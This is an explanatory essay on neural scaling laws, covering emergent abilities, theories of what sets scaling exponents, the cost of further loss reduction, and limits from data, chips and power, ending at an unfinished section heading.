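Some skills seem to appear only in models above a certain size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If most fine distinctions emerged this way, plots made with small models would be of little use for forecasting them.

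Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent emergent abilities to the way tests are scored. Suppose a test gives a mark for a sum only if all five digits of the answer are correct. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole sum right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of getting the whole sum right |
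|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |

The number of correct digits rises by one at each step, while the score on whole sums stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 sums, the weakest of these models would probably get none right, and a researcher might conclude that it cannot add at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on arithmetic. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, scores rose steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice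 mark with no partial credit. Someone who needs a correct sum still experiences a jump, because an answer with one wrong digit is no use, but partial credit lets a forecaster anticipate it.

Later work found jumps that remain under smoother scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random starts and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes the networks split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the split remained when the team replaced exact match with a continuous loss. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size, so someone who trained only one network per size could see a sudden jump where the average over many networks rises fairly smoothly. The team also reset part of an existing language model with 500 million parameters and retrained it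 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. The results again split in two, while a version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently learned the question format.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links sudden gains in ability to attention, the mechanism in a transformer that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. The study covered ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but all ten did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. The jump came when attention settled on the relevant earlier tokens. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model saved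 just before the jump recovered most of the skill. In an artificial task, a network given the correct pattern from the start learned almost immediately, so a lack of scale is not always what prevents learning.

Some tasks require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, regardless of how it is scored. In other cases, a small model has the ability but does not show it. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Snell and colleagues that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can bring out abilities that smaller models seemed to lack.

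The order in which models learn skills may be easier to predict than the timing. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of models from four families. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic came late. The agreement did not hold when the team measured each model against its own best score.

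### Why better prediction of web text helps less with hard mathematics

Even when loss falls as predicted and the scoring is fair, progress on hard tasks can slow, because the training text is mostly about other things. Beren makes this argument about Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers used because it was available. It contains some mathematics and code, so a weak model that gets better at predicting it also gets better at mathematics. As models grow, they keep getting better at predicting web text, but their mathematics improves more slowly. They learn forum styles, celebrity gossip and news reports long before any serious mathematics, because those are so much more common. Beren thinks that more training on web text would still improve hard mathematics, but extremely slowly.

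The same argument helps explain Hooker's small models. Training on text rich in mathematics and code lets a smaller model learn those skills from less data. Beren adds, somewhat cynically, that such text also resembles the benchmarks more closely, which would account for part of the rise in leaderboard scores.

Beren describes the post as largely tacit knowledge from training models, and does not measure the slope. The evidence that training data determine how one loss translates into another fits the argument, but does not show that the link to hard mathematics weakens as models grow. The leading developers' results cannot settle the matter because, as Beren points out, nobody now trains language models on web pages alone, as the Chinchilla study did. A direct test would be to train models of increasing size on ordinary web text and plot their scores on hard mathematics against their loss,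 then do the same with a mix containing much more mathematics. If Beren is right, the scores of the models trained on web text will level off while their loss keeps falling as the scaling law predicts, and the scores of the others will keep rising for longer.

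## Finding out what limits a model's resolution

A model that confuses two cases may have too few parameters, too little data, or training data in which the difference between the cases rarely appears. More scale helps only if it supplies what the model lacks, and the exponent determines how much. Fitting a curve gives the exponent but doesn't explain it, and without an explanation we can't tell whether a new method could change it. The simplest explanation builds on the example of the rail and its temperature intervals, and is based on how many intervals a domain needs when many things vary at once.

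### Why halving the cells takes 2^d times the parameters

Suppose the rail's length depends on d quantities, such as temperature, the pull on its ends and the age of the steel. Sharma and Kaplan get from there to an exponent in three steps:

1. Rescale every quantity to run from 0 to 1 and cut the domain into cells of side s. Each direction has 1/s intervals, so covering the domain takes N = s^(−d) cells. If s is 0.1, one quantity needs 10 cells, two need 100 and ten need 10 billion.
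2. Store a sloping fit for each cell, as the rail model with sloping segments did. A smooth function curves away from the fit by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴.
3. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

Halving the side of the cells always cuts the loss to a sixteenth, but it takes 2^d times as many parameters, where d is the number of quantities. A model with 100 cells needs 400 when there are two quantities, and a model with a billion parameters needs about a trillion when there are ten.

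| Directions of variation (d) | Exponent (4/d) | Extra parameters to halve the cell side | Extra parameters to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 2 | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1,024 times | 5.7 times |
| 53 | 0.075 | 9 million billion times | 9,700 times |

The last row is the number of directions that Kaplan's exponent for language models would imply.

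The argument carries over to neural networks because many of them are built from units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. A network of such units computes a function made of linear pieces. It can have far more pieces than parameters, but it cannot adjust them independently, so Sharma and Kaplan expect the number of parameters, N, to limit the resolution. The loss of a language model follows the same rule, because when the predicted probabilities are slightly off, the extra loss grows with the square of the error.

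The same arithmetic applies to data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) points out that if D examples are scattered at random over the domain, the distance from a new case to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). Halving that distance therefore takes 2^d times as many examples.

For a domain with many directions, this supports the claim that more scale keeps working. When each halving of the cells takes thousands of times more parameters, the loss falls gradually over many orders of magnitude of parameters before it reaches the floor. Each improvement also takes an extremely large amount of compute.

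### Measuring the intrinsic dimension

The size of the raw input is a poor guide to d. Photographs of one cup on a turntable contain millions of pixel values, but only the angle changes, so their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions of variation, is 1. The photographs lie along a curve in the space of all images. Researchers call such a set the data manifold, and Sharma and Kaplan count only the variations that matter for the task as part of it. They conjecture that a network learns to map its inputs onto this manifold before dividing it up, so the d in the formula is the manifold's intrinsic dimension.

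To measure the dimension d, they record the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer produces for each input, and treat each list as a point in space. For every point they find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second nearest. In d dimensions, the share of points for which r₂/r₁ exceeds μ is μ^(−d). On a line, half the points have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first. On a plane a quarter do, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. Plotting the logarithm of the share against the logarithm of μ gives a straight line with slope −d.

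Sharma and Kaplan found that the method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and that its estimates are usually too low beyond that. In 90 dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically less than 1 per cent further away than its nearest, so the estimate depends on tiny differences in distance.

The method can also return a dimension where none exists. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines addition on a clock face, where the count starts again after the last hour. The answers follow an exact algebraic rule and do not lie on a smooth surface, yet the estimators give a plausible dimension. The fitted exponent also changed by about half from one clock size to another. Before measuring a dimension, researchers should therefore check that small changes in the input produce small changes in the answer.

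### Teacher networks, photographs and text

Sharma and Kaplan first tested the formula where they could control d. They used a teacher network with random parameters to compute a function of 2 to 19 inputs, then trained student networks of many sizes to imitate it from unlimited examples. The measured intrinsic dimension matched 4 divided by the measured exponent almost exactly. When they raised the error to a power p instead of squaring it, the exponent changed to 2p/d, as the cell argument predicts.

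The evidence for the formula was weaker on real images. The formula fitted small networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Other groups, using stronger networks, had found an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8, which also fit the formula. The trends were less clear on three other collections, of handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers. Bahri and colleagues found no clear match on standard image collections when they varied the amount of data.

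In some sciences, the intrinsic dimension is known before training starts. For example, physicists train networks to approximate slow calculations of how likely each outcome of a particle collision is, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of quantities needed to describe the collision. According to *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), the formula holds in practice as a lower bound on the exponent. Researchers in such fields can estimate by hand the resources needed for finer resolution.

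For language, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan compared this with measurements on a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They found a dimension of at least 90 when they used the last token of each of 10,000 different texts, but about 7 when they used 1,024 tokens from one continuous passage. They concluded that a single number may not describe the data manifold of language well.

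### A bound that simple targets can beat

Sharma and Kaplan state the formula as a lower bound, with an exponent of at least 4/d, so the mismatch for language doesn't refute it. With 90 dimensions, the bound is 0.044. Both 0.076 and the much larger 0.348 from the re-fitted Chinchilla formula satisfy it, so this is a weak test.

*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses the bound to explain why the exponents for language are so small. But it is a lower bound on the exponent, so a high dimension allows a small exponent without requiring one.

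Estimating the dimension from the curve is no more reliable. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses d = 2/α, the formula for cells with flat values, and gets 26.3 dimensions from Kaplan's exponent and about 5.7 from Chinchilla's. It attributes the higher figure to under-trained models, though the missing floor in Kaplan's fit is at least as likely a cause. Depending on the fit and the formula, estimates of the dimension of language range from about 6 to 53, while direct measurement gives 90 or more.

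A model can beat the bound when its target splits into parts. Sharma and Kaplan built teachers that added up separate functions, such as one of three inputs and another of six. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the parts' dimensions, but the exponent was the one expected for the largest part alone, because a network can model each part separately and add the results. Under this rule, a problem with 30 directions that splits into ten independent problems of three directions needs only about 1.7 times the parameters to halve its loss, compared with about 180 times without the split. So even the theory most favourable to endless scale allows structure to give finer resolution in place of added scale, provided that the learner finds the structure or somebody builds it in.

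### Finding which resource is scarce

The cell argument assumes that the model has plenty of data and too few parameters, or the reverse. Bahri and colleagues call a model resolution-limited when its error depends on how finely its scarce resource covers the data manifold. Adding more of the plentiful resource reduces a different part of the error, which they call variance-limited. A model trained on a random sample of D examples gives slightly different predictions from one trained on unlimited data, and the average squared difference shrinks in proportion to 1/D. The results of a finite-width network likewise scatter around those of an infinitely wide one, by an amount proportional to 1/width. The exponent of this error is 1 in every domain.

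| | Adding data | Adding parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Data scarce, parameters plentiful | Resolution-limited, with an exponent proportional to 1/d | Variance-limited, with an exponent of 1 in width |
| Parameters scarce, data plentiful | Variance-limited, with an exponent of 1 | Resolution-limited, with an exponent proportional to 1/d |

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, stress that both kinds of scaling occur in the same model at once, one for each resource.

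Training the same model on D, 2D and 4D examples is enough for a rough diagnosis. If the loss has the form P + B × D^(−β), where P is the plateau set by the model's size, each doubling of the data removes 2^(−β) times as much loss as the doubling before it. If the losses are 0.500, 0.450 and 0.425, the second doubling removed half as much as the first, so β is 1 and the loss is approaching a plateau of 0.400. This model already has plenty of data, since even unlimited data would lower the loss by only another 0.025. If the losses are instead 0.500, 0.450 and 0.405, the second doubling removed 90 per cent as much as the first, so β is about 0.15 and more data will keep lowering the loss over many more doublings.

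The same test works for model size, but the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so in the variance-limited case each doubling of parameters removes about 71 per cent as much loss as the last. These differences are small, so each point should average several runs from different random starts, as Bahri and colleagues did. They found exponents of 1 for several network designs, both in models with about 1,000 parameters and far more data, and in very wide networks with about 100 examples. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples can't replace the test, because a model's size can start to slow its gains from data while it still has many more parameters than examples, as Atanasov and colleagues note.

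Bahri and colleagues also checked whether an easier question gives a better exponent. They merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs, into fewer, broader ones and trained networks on growing amounts of data. The error depended on the number of classes, but the exponent did not visibly change. Adding random noise to photographs from CIFAR-10 changed the exponent strongly. Bahri and colleagues infer that the networks mostly learn the structure of the pictures, whatever the labels. This fits poorly with Sharma and Kaplan's definition of the manifold, since telling animals from vehicles should depend on fewer variations than telling a beaver from an otter. A funder who accepts coarser answers will probably not see error fall any faster with extra data, but cleaner inputs might help.

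### Why equally likely cases are quick to learn

Many domains consist of separate cases rather than smooth variation, and in these, how often each case occurs matters more than distance. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) analyses the simplest learner for such domains, which sees cases at random and gets a case right if it has seen that case at least once.

If case k turns up with probability p_k, the chance of not having met it after D examples is (1 − p_k)^D, or about e^(−p_k × D). The error is the chance that the next case is a new one, which is the sum over all cases of

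p_k × e^(−p_k × D)

If there are K equally likely cases, every p_k is 1/K and the sum is e^(−D/K), an exponential. Novikov proves that the error instead falls as a power law, D^(−β/(1+β)), when the cases have a long tail, with the probability of the kth most common one proportional to k^(−(1+β)).

The table compares a domain of 1,000 equally likely cases with an infinite domain in which the kth case has probability 0.61/k². In the infinite domain, β is therefore 1 and the error falls as 1/√D.

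| Examples | Error with 1,000 equally likely cases | Error with a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.67% | 0.98% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 0.69% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.22% |

The long-tailed domain starts out easier because a few common cases make up most of it. When cases are equally likely, each further tenfold cut in the error takes another 2,300 examples, while with the long tail it multiplies the total number of examples needed by 100. The learner's error on each case still falls exponentially. The power law comes from adding up the errors on rarer and rarer cases, some of which the learner has never seen.

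A domain with a limited number of equally likely cases is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a learner always needs more data. A smooth domain can resemble it once the user fixes how fine the answers have to be. Cells of side s divide the domain into K = s^(−d) cases. If these are equally likely and the learner stores one answer per cell, the share of empty cells falls exponentially with the number of examples. Halving the cell width multiplies K by 2^d, so the learner needs more data because the user wants finer resolution, not because it learns slowly at a given resolution.

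Novikov admits that this learner has an important limitation, since seeing one case teaches it nothing about any other. A real network generalizes, so it can do better. The model also assumes that examples arrive at random, so its power law doesn't apply when a trainer deliberately picks rare cases.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

The main rival to the cell argument for language uses the same mathematics. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) describes a conjecture by Michaud and colleagues that predicting text involves many separate skills, called quanta, and that models learn the most frequently used ones first. If the loss that each skill removes falls with its rank k as k^(−(1+β)), then a model that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−β). With more scale, the model learns rarer skills, and there is always another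 one to learn as long as the tail continues. A different mix of text would have a different tail and so a different exponent.

In its simplest form, where the number of skills grows in proportion to N, the theory also predicts an exponent of β for parameters and a smaller one, β/(1+β), for data. The re-fitted Chinchilla exponent for parameters, 0.348, implies 0.26 for data, but the same fit gave 0.366. Sharma and Kaplan also note that data exponents are usually slightly larger than parameter exponents. Either the number of skills does not grow in proportion to N, or something else slows the gains from parameters. Brill leaves open how a parameter count converts into the capacity to learn skills.

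Brill tries to derive both the skills and the manifold from one picture. Every possible input is a point on a grid, and neighbouring points are linked if the same behaviour is right for both, which happens at random. Physicists call the study of such networks percolation. When links are rare, the grid breaks up into many separate clusters, each of which is a skill, and an input with no links can only be memorized. At a critical density of links, cluster sizes follow a power law. With still more links, one giant cluster takes over, and learning becomes fitting a single manifold, as Sharma and Kaplan describe.

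According to this theory, the two explanations hold for different domains. A model of the forces between atoms, where the same physical laws apply everywhere, would presumably be in the single-manifold state, while a chatbot that writes sonnets and plays chess would be closer to the other state. But Brill tested the theory only on artificial datasets. At the critical density, the theory predicts a data exponent of about one half for a high-dimensional domain, well above any measured for language.

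### Redundancy and the statistics of text

A third group of theories starts from how variation in the data is spread over independent directions. Very wide networks behave much like linear models with a fixed set of features, which mathematicians analyse through a function called a kernel. Each kernel has a spectrum, a list of the amounts of variation along each direction, in decreasing order. Bahri and colleagues show that if the ith amount falls as i^(−(1+a)), the loss falls with exponent a in both dataset size and parameter count. If the data lie on a smooth manifold, its dimension d limits how slowly the spectrum can fall, which again gives an exponent proportional to 1/d.

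Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, give a formula for the data exponent:

α = 2s / (2s + 1/β)

In this formula, s measures the smoothness of the target and β measures how steeply the spectrum falls. The paper calls a flat spectrum redundant. With s at 0.5, raising β from 1.25 to 4 raises the exponent from 0.56 to 0.80. If a dataset mixes several domains, the one with the flattest spectrum sets the exponent for the whole mixture.

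If the formula applied to large language models, reducing redundancy in the data would make the scaling curve steeper, not just lower, and the claim that only scale helps would be badly wrong. But the proof covers kernel regression, and extending it to transformers requires assuming that the spectrum keeps its shape during training. The paper also misstates its main assumption, giving the spectrum's decay as i^(−1/β) when the results need i^(−β).

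In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict data exponents from two measurements of the text, without using kernels. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get farther apart. The other is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and its exponents closely matched those of GPT-2 and LLaMA style models that they trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. This is some of the best evidence that the data determine the exponent, though it comes from small training runs.

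Power-law scaling does not require a smooth manifold. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained neural networks on random walks, which are sequences of steps between linked points. These sequences have no obvious manifold, yet a power law described how loss fell with model size better than an exponential did, with about a fifteenth of the squared error.

### Features packed into too few dimensions

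These theories all trace the exponent to the data, but a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology traces it mainly to the model. A transformer's width (m) is the length of the embedding that represents each token. A typical model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more abstract concepts, in embeddings of at most a few thousand numbers each.

A space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. A model that represents more features than that has to let their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, and the overlaps cause errors. The typical overlap between many directions packed as evenly as possible is about 1/√m. The loss depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls as 1/m.

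Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this on a small network that compresses a list of features and then restores it. They used weight decay to control how many features the network packed in. With little packing, a network of width m kept roughly the m most common features and ignored the others. Its loss then followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the theory of skills. With heavy packing, the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequencies, and faster only when the frequencies were very uneven. In four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width.

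Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add two more sources of error. Layers in a transformer do similar work and average out each other's mistakes, which gives a loss proportional to 1 divided by the number of layers (ℓ). Training also slows down as predictions approach certainty, because of the function that turns the model's scores into probabilities, and this leaves an error that falls as the cube root of training time (τ). Together,

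L = L₀ + c₁/m + c₂/ℓ + c₃/τ^(1/3)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constant factors. Since parameters grow as m²ℓ, the best-shaped model has an exponent of 1/3 for parameters. If every training step uses new text, the exponent for data is also 1/3, and the one for compute is 1/6. The re-fitted Chinchilla exponents are 0.348, 0.366 and 0.178, which is close agreement for a theory that did not use them.

If Liu and Gore are right, better data or a better training recipe lowers only the constant factors of current language models, and the slope stays fixed unless the basic design changes. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, thinks that a design whose layers did different jobs could steepen it. Liu and Gore also argue that once a dataset is good and varied enough, the model needs more training steps, not more text, and can reuse the text it has, which weakens the claim that finer resolution requires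 more data. Vigl's results on particle jets, where repeated examples were a poor substitute for new ones, are a reason for caution, although that is a very different domain.

The detailed fits are less clear-cut than the headline numbers. When Liu let all the exponents vary, the depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, so the fit hardly constrains it. The data exponent was 0.30 ± 0.01, clearly below 1/3. Liu and Gore say the amount of data only approximately tracks training time.

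### Experiments that could separate the theories

Fitting more curves will not show which of these explanations is right. Novikov shows that differences in how quickly learners learn, in how often cases occur, or in how variation is spread over directions can all produce a power law of the same form. Even an exponent of 1 in width can come from either random variance or superposition. Averaging the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts should remove much of the variance, but not an error that every network makes because it has too few dimensions.

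To separate the theories, a researcher has to change the data. The manifold, skill and redundancy theories all predict that training on a different kind of text will change the slope of the curve, while Liu and Gore predict that only its height will move. Most existing evidence favours the view that the data sets the slope. Hestness and colleagues found similar slopes for different model designs but very different ones for different domains, and Bahri and colleagues found that noise changed the slope. But much of that work did not fit a floor, used small models or studied images, and Liu and Gore make their claim only for large language models late in training. They suggest that both views could hold, with the data setting the slope early on, while predictions are still vague, and the model's design setting it later.

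The decisive experiment would be to train two series of transformers of the same design and increasing size, one on ordinary web text and the other on something much narrower, such as computer code. Both series would have to include models large enough to make sharp predictions, and both fitted curves would need a floor, a constant term for the loss that scaling can't remove. If the exponents differ, forecasters will have to measure the exponent separately for each domain, and changing the data may be a way to improve it. If they match, the exponent from one large language model will work for the others.

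## Calculating what the next improvement costs and how long scaling can go on

The exponent, whether set by the data or by the model's design, determines how much more of a resource the next improvement requires. The reducible loss, which is the part of the loss above the floor, equals a × X^(−b), where X is a resource such as tokens, parameters or FLOPs. Halving it means doubling X^b, which takes 2^(1/b) times as much X, whatever the value of a.

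| Exponent | To cut the reducible loss by 10% | To halve it | To quarter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 4 times | 9,100 times | 84 million times |
| 0.15 | 2 times | 100 times | 10,300 times |
| 0.178 | 1.8 times | 49 times | 2,400 times |
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

The first exponent is the one Kaplan and colleagues found for parameters. They assumed no floor on the loss, so that row treats all of it as reducible. Chinchilla's original constants give an exponent of roughly 0.15 for compute, and the re-fit gives 0.178. An exponent of 0.5 is close to what Hestness and colleagues found for data when an image model gets five guesses per image.

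At constant prices and an exponent of 0.178, a developer who has spent $100 million on a training run would need a $4.9 billion run to halve the reducible loss and a run of about $240 billion to halve it again. The total loss falls by a smaller proportion. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the re-fitted Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.31, of which 0.49 is reducible, so 49 times the compute lowers the total to about 2.07.

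### Ord's case that returns to scale are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord bases an argument on this arithmetic in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. Under Kaplan's fits, if accuracy is the reciprocal of the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow much faster than the third power. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. Ord remarks that in any other part of life we would expect 70 times the resources to produce a noticeable improvement.

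Better algorithms do not change his conclusion. He cites an estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, but this lowers the constant factor without changing the exponent.

Ord also thinks Chinchilla's results look worse than Kaplan's, because the curve of loss against compute flattens on log axes. But a floor on the loss would produce the same bend, and the forecast depends heavily on whether it uses the whole loss or only the reducible part above the floor. If compute rises fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, for much the same models, halving the whole loss with an exponent of 0.05 takes about five and a half years, while halving the reducible loss with an exponent of 0.178 takes about a year and a half.

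The main reply to Ord is that small drops in loss have made models far more useful, and he accepts much of this argument. Developers had room to multiply their spending thousands of times, and a system that could replace more than half of human labour would repay enormous costs. Financial returns may therefore grow faster than spending, even though accuracy improves very slowly.

The best public evidence for this reply is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. It gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which are the models as they come out of pretraining. Log-perplexity is the ordinary loss, measured in nats per token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

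GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing major new results on open problems in mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric average probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token. The differences add up over many tokens, so a drop of 0.15 means the better model assigns about 3 million times as much probability to the correct text over 100 tokens.

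It is less certain whether the lower loss caused the new abilities. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but notes that everything else about the models was improving over the same period. Pachocki himself notes that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their log-perplexity, and that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A forecaster can therefore estimate the cost of the next drop in loss, but not what the model will be able to do afterwards.

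### The unknown floor

Mathematically, scaling can lower the loss forever, because a power law with a floor never reaches the floor. In practice, each halving of the gap between the loss and the floor requires multiplying data or compute by the same large factor, and leaves half as much to gain.

Nobody knows the floor of OpenAI's test. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, with each small gain bringing a larger leap in ability. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, and the compute needed to reach that range depends heavily on the floor. If the exponent of 0.178, which comes from web text, also held for this test, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 6 times the compute with a floor of 0.50, 25 times with a floor of 0.60 and 290 times with a floor of 0.65. With a floor of 0.70, no amount of compute would be enough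 to reach 0.69.

### How long human text will last

Running out of text is a more immediate problem. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised their figures in 2024. They started from about 250 billion pages in Google's index, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At roughly four bytes per token, the indexed web comes to about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of it without much harm to the model, and allowed for up to a fivefold gain from training on the same text several times. This gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

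The largest training sets of 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset size was growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, a fortyfold increase to the whole stock of about 400 trillion tokens takes a little over four years. The median forecast is therefore that developers will be using the whole stock by 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on all of it would have 20 trillion parameters and need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs.

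The date depends little on the size of the stock, since ten times as much text would last less than three years longer at the same rate of growth. Images and video add the equivalent of perhaps 1,650 trillion tokens, but it is unclear how much they would help a model draw finer distinctions in text. The usable share of the web could also grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models trained for long enough benefit from text that developers normally discard. But they estimate that using all of Common Crawl would become worthwhile only at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, some 2,000 times the compute of today's largest pretraining runs.

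Data runs short much sooner in narrow domains, and in some it already has. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that collections of mathematics, code and text in less common languages are often orders of magnitude smaller than the available compute could use.

### Training on the same text again

The obvious response to a shortage is to show the model its data more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what the repeats are worth and proposed replacing D in Chinchilla's formula with a quantity of effective data:

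effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes over them, and R* is a constant fitted to the results. If R* were 4, the first repeat would be worth 88 per cent as much as fresh text, and the first four repeats together would be worth about 2.5 passes over fresh text. No number of repeats could make the total worth more than five times the original amount of fresh text.

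In this formula repeats become worthless but never harmful. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on between 50 million and 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. After many passes, the loss on new text stopped falling and began to rise, because the models were overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training text that don't carry over to anything else. The simplest version of their formula adds a penalty for this:

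L = L₀ + A × N^(−α) + B × (U × (1 + R))^(−β) + P × R × N / U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats, R, and the size of the model, N, shrinks with the amount of unique text, and depends on a fitted constant, P. At a fixed compute budget, however, a larger model trained for fewer passes incurs a smaller penalty. For a given amount of unique text, the budget fixes N × (1 + R), so N × R equals a constant minus N and falls as the model grows.

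They tested this with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Chinchilla's formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, for a loss of 3.02. The effective-data approach gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, for a loss of 2.96. The fullest version of the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, for a loss of 2.88. Weight decay ten times stronger than usual also cut the penalty by about 70 per cent.

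These models are very small by commercial standards, so the exact number of useful passes over the data may not hold for larger ones. But the results make it harder to believe Liu and Gore's suggestion that a model can keep reusing a good dataset. Repeating data increases the effective size of a fixed dataset by only a modest factor and doesn't give the steady growth in D that a scaling law requires.

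### Money, chips and power up to 2030

Epoch AI has studied the physical limits on scaling. Companies have discussed data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, which would support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOPs. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train. A run spread over several sites could draw on 2 to 45 gigawatts. According to The Decoder, the study also estimates that by 2030 factories could make the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip for training AI, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOPs.

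Construction has kept pace so far. Epoch AI reports that the record computing capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. Six months of that would come to 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, which is already within the range for 2030. Training across several campuses, which Epoch AI notes Google DeepMind has done, could also make power easier to find.

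Scaling also depends on money. Ord's condition is that each model should earn enough to pay for the next training run, and companies that meet it can keep scaling until they run short of power, chips or data.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest pretraining runs today use around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Increasing that 600-fold, to 3 × 10²⁹, would cut the reducible loss to about a third at an exponent of 0.178. Cutting it to a quarter would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOPs, more than the chip estimate allows. A compute-optimal run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOPs would also need nearly a quadrillion tokens, more than twice the effective stock of human text, so on these estimates text will run out before power or chips do.

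### OpenAI's measurements and Sutskever's age of research

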